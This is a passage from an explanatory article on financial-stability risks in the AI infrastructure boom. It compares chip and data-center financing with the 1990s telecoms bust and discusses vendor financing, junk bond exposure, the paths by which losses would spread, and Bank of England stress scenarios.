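Fiber also holds its value longer than chips do. Much of the fiber from the 1990s still carries traffic, and the companies that bought it cheaply after the bankruptcies could run profitable networks on it. George Calhoun, a professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, told Paoli that chips improve much faster than fiber or wireless equipment, so AI hardware could become uncompetitive before its owners have paid for it.

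A glut of chips wouldn't last as long as a glut of fiber, because chips have a shorter life. If chips last five years and companies stop buying them, roughly a fifth of the existing capacity disappears each year. Unused fiber stays in the ground and can keep prices low for much longer. A shorter glut would help companies that survived the first few years, but not lenders whose collateral was the chips.

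Lenders have mostly financed buildings so far, but JPMorgan expects chips to need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

In the 1990s, equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Lucent lent telecoms companies money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing. When Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a large user of its chips, analysts immediately saw a resemblance to vendor financing, according to Tunguz (2025).

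Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends all of it on chips that cost the chip company $3 billion to make:

| | Chip company's result |
|---|---|
| Sales it reports | $10 billion |
| Profit on those sales | $7 billion |
| Change in its cash | −$3 billion |
| Value of its stake, at the price it paid | $10 billion |

The $10 billion of sales looks like outside demand, but the chip company supplied the money. The stake could be an excellent investment if the developer later finds enough paying customers. If the developer fails, the chip company has to write off the $10 billion stake, which wipes out its $7 billion profit and leaves a $3 billion loss. It also loses a customer that investors expected to keep buying.

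The Bank of England calls these arrangements "self-reinforcing capital loops" and warns that AI companies' revenue forecasts may depend on them. When one company spends less, another sells less and has less money to invest in the first.

Investing in a customer is safer than lending to it in one important way, because the investment can't push the customer into default. A telecoms company that borrowed from Lucent had to repay the loan on schedule even if its network was half empty, but an AI developer owes nothing on money it raised by selling shares.

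Guarantees are closer to the old loans. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus, Broadcom's for Anthropic's chips and Nvidia's agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity total at most about $140 billion. The suppliers would have to pay when their customers were in trouble, which is probably when their own sales would be falling.

InvestorPlace's *What the Dot-Com Bust Teaches About Today's AI Vendor Financing* argues that vendor financing does little harm if the chain ends with people who pay for services because they work. That seems right, but it leaves open how much those people will pay. The article also overstates the damage to the lenders by saying Cisco went "belly-up". Cisco's shares collapsed, but the company survived.

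### Where the weaker borrowers are

Specialist data center companies such as CoreWeave, sometimes called neoclouds, most resemble the telecoms borrowers. They rent out computing power, often borrow against their chips, and have no search engine or online shop to support them if demand falls. Many also have to keep borrowing to grow.

They and other lower-rated AI companies have quickly become important in the junk bond market. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up 1% of a leading junk bond index. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for 41% of US junk bond sales, excluding sales that only replaced old debt, according to the Bank of England. The Bank also cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

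By autumn these borrowers found it harder to raise money. Parekh reports that AI debt sales worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and quotes a data center executive who told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre."

The drop looks steeper than it was because Nvidia and SpaceX together sold $50 billion of bonds in June. Excluding those two sales, the total fell from $63 billion to $23 billion. That is still a large fall, but one or two large deals can change a month's total a lot.

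Interest rates are perhaps better evidence. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November, according to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026). Analysts told investors that selling new bonds would become much harder if yields reached around 8%. Higher Treasury yields caused part of the increase, but the Bank of England also found in November that spreads had widened for lower-rated AI borrowers, according to EconoTimes.

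Lenders were still willing to finance AI. Microsoft and Meta sold $40 billion of dollar bonds within a week in late October and early November, and investors had ordered more than $150 billion. Lenders appear to have started distinguishing between companies that can repay from existing profits and companies that need AI to succeed. This is healthy for lenders, but it makes it more likely that some smaller borrowers will fail.

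### How losses would spread

A downturn would probably begin with one or more hyperscalers cutting spending. Chip companies would lose sales, and neoclouds and landlords would lose customers. AI developers might find it harder to raise money from the technology companies that have invested in them.

Lenders may think they have spread their risk across several of these companies when they haven't. Schmedders (2026) calls this "Different deals, same customer" in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. A pension fund could own Meta's bonds, Hyperion's bonds and a loan to CoreWeave, which rents computing power to Meta, and all three investments would depend on Meta.

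Shares in data center landlords offer less protection against a fall in the stock market than they once did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that they used to fall about 0.5% when the market fell 1%, but now fall about 1%. They have also begun to move more closely with the shares of companies outside AI.

Insurers, pension funds and bond funds hold most of the hyperscalers' bonds. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers made up 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt. The Bank of England thinks this has helped contain the risk so far, but JPMorgan expected technology to overtake banking as the largest sector in that market by the end of 2026.

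Stock market losses would be much larger. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 in June, up from a quarter in 2022. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about as much as the Bank of England's total for the hyperscalers' debts and commitments. Prices had only partly recovered by the following week.

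This may be why Federal Reserve staff worry more about share prices than about technology companies' debt, as Fortune's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* reports. Americans have been saving unusually little because their shares have risen, and Citi expects them to save more and spend less if share prices fall.

Lower investment would also slow the economy directly. AI investment accounted for more than half of US economic growth in recent quarters, according to Ma. If it equals 2.5% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. If that spending then holds at its new record level, it adds nothing to growth the next year. If it instead falls by 20%, it subtracts about 0.7 points. The true effects are smaller because the US imports many of its chips, and imports don't count toward GDP.

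Citi's forecast is consistent with what happened after the last technology boom, when the 2001 recession was also mild and lasted eight months. But AI investment is now more than twice as large a share of the economy as telecoms investment was at its peak.

### Could it become a financial crisis?

The Bank of England has tested how a collapse in AI valuations might affect Britain. In its July scenario, US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and spreads on corporate bonds rise by 3.5 percentage points. That increase would cut the price of a ten-year bond with a 5% coupon from $1,000 to about $767 if government bond yields stayed the same, but they would probably fall in a recession, which would reduce the loss.

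British output falls by 2.2 percentage points in the scenario. Wider credit spreads account for about half of the effect and share prices for just over a third, so bonds matter more than the Federal Reserve staff's concerns might suggest. British banks had passed the Bank's earlier stress tests, which covered downturns at least this severe. However, the scenario assumes government bond markets keep working well, and the Bank says the damage could be greater if they don't.

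Most researchers and central banks do not predict a crisis. The January 2026 BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* said that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought it "would be premature to conclude" that AI infrastructure posed the kind of risk associated with past credit booms. Hyperscalers have sold most of their 2026 bonds since then, so both judgments may now be a little too reassuring.

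The Bank of England sounded more worried in November, when it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. But large swings in AI shares that autumn had done little damage elsewhere, and the Bank still considered the British financial system resilient.

A financial crisis would probably require lenders and investors who had themselves borrowed heavily. Investors lost a great deal of money in the telecoms bust, but it didn't bring down the banking system, because shareholders and bond funds were able to absorb many of the losses. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had financed their mortgage investments with short-term borrowing, so they had to sell when prices fell, which pushed prices down further.

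The lenders financing AI look more like the first group. An insurer that owns an Amazon bond can usually wait for repayment if the bond's price falls. The Bank of England is more concerned about hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily to buy both shares and government bonds. If they lost enough on AI shares, they might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders. Governments with no connection to AI would then pay more to borrow.

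Some data center lending has also begun to resemble mortgage lending before 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that lenders are making data center mortgages to sell them to other investors. A lender that plans to sell a loan within months has less reason to check whether the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years.
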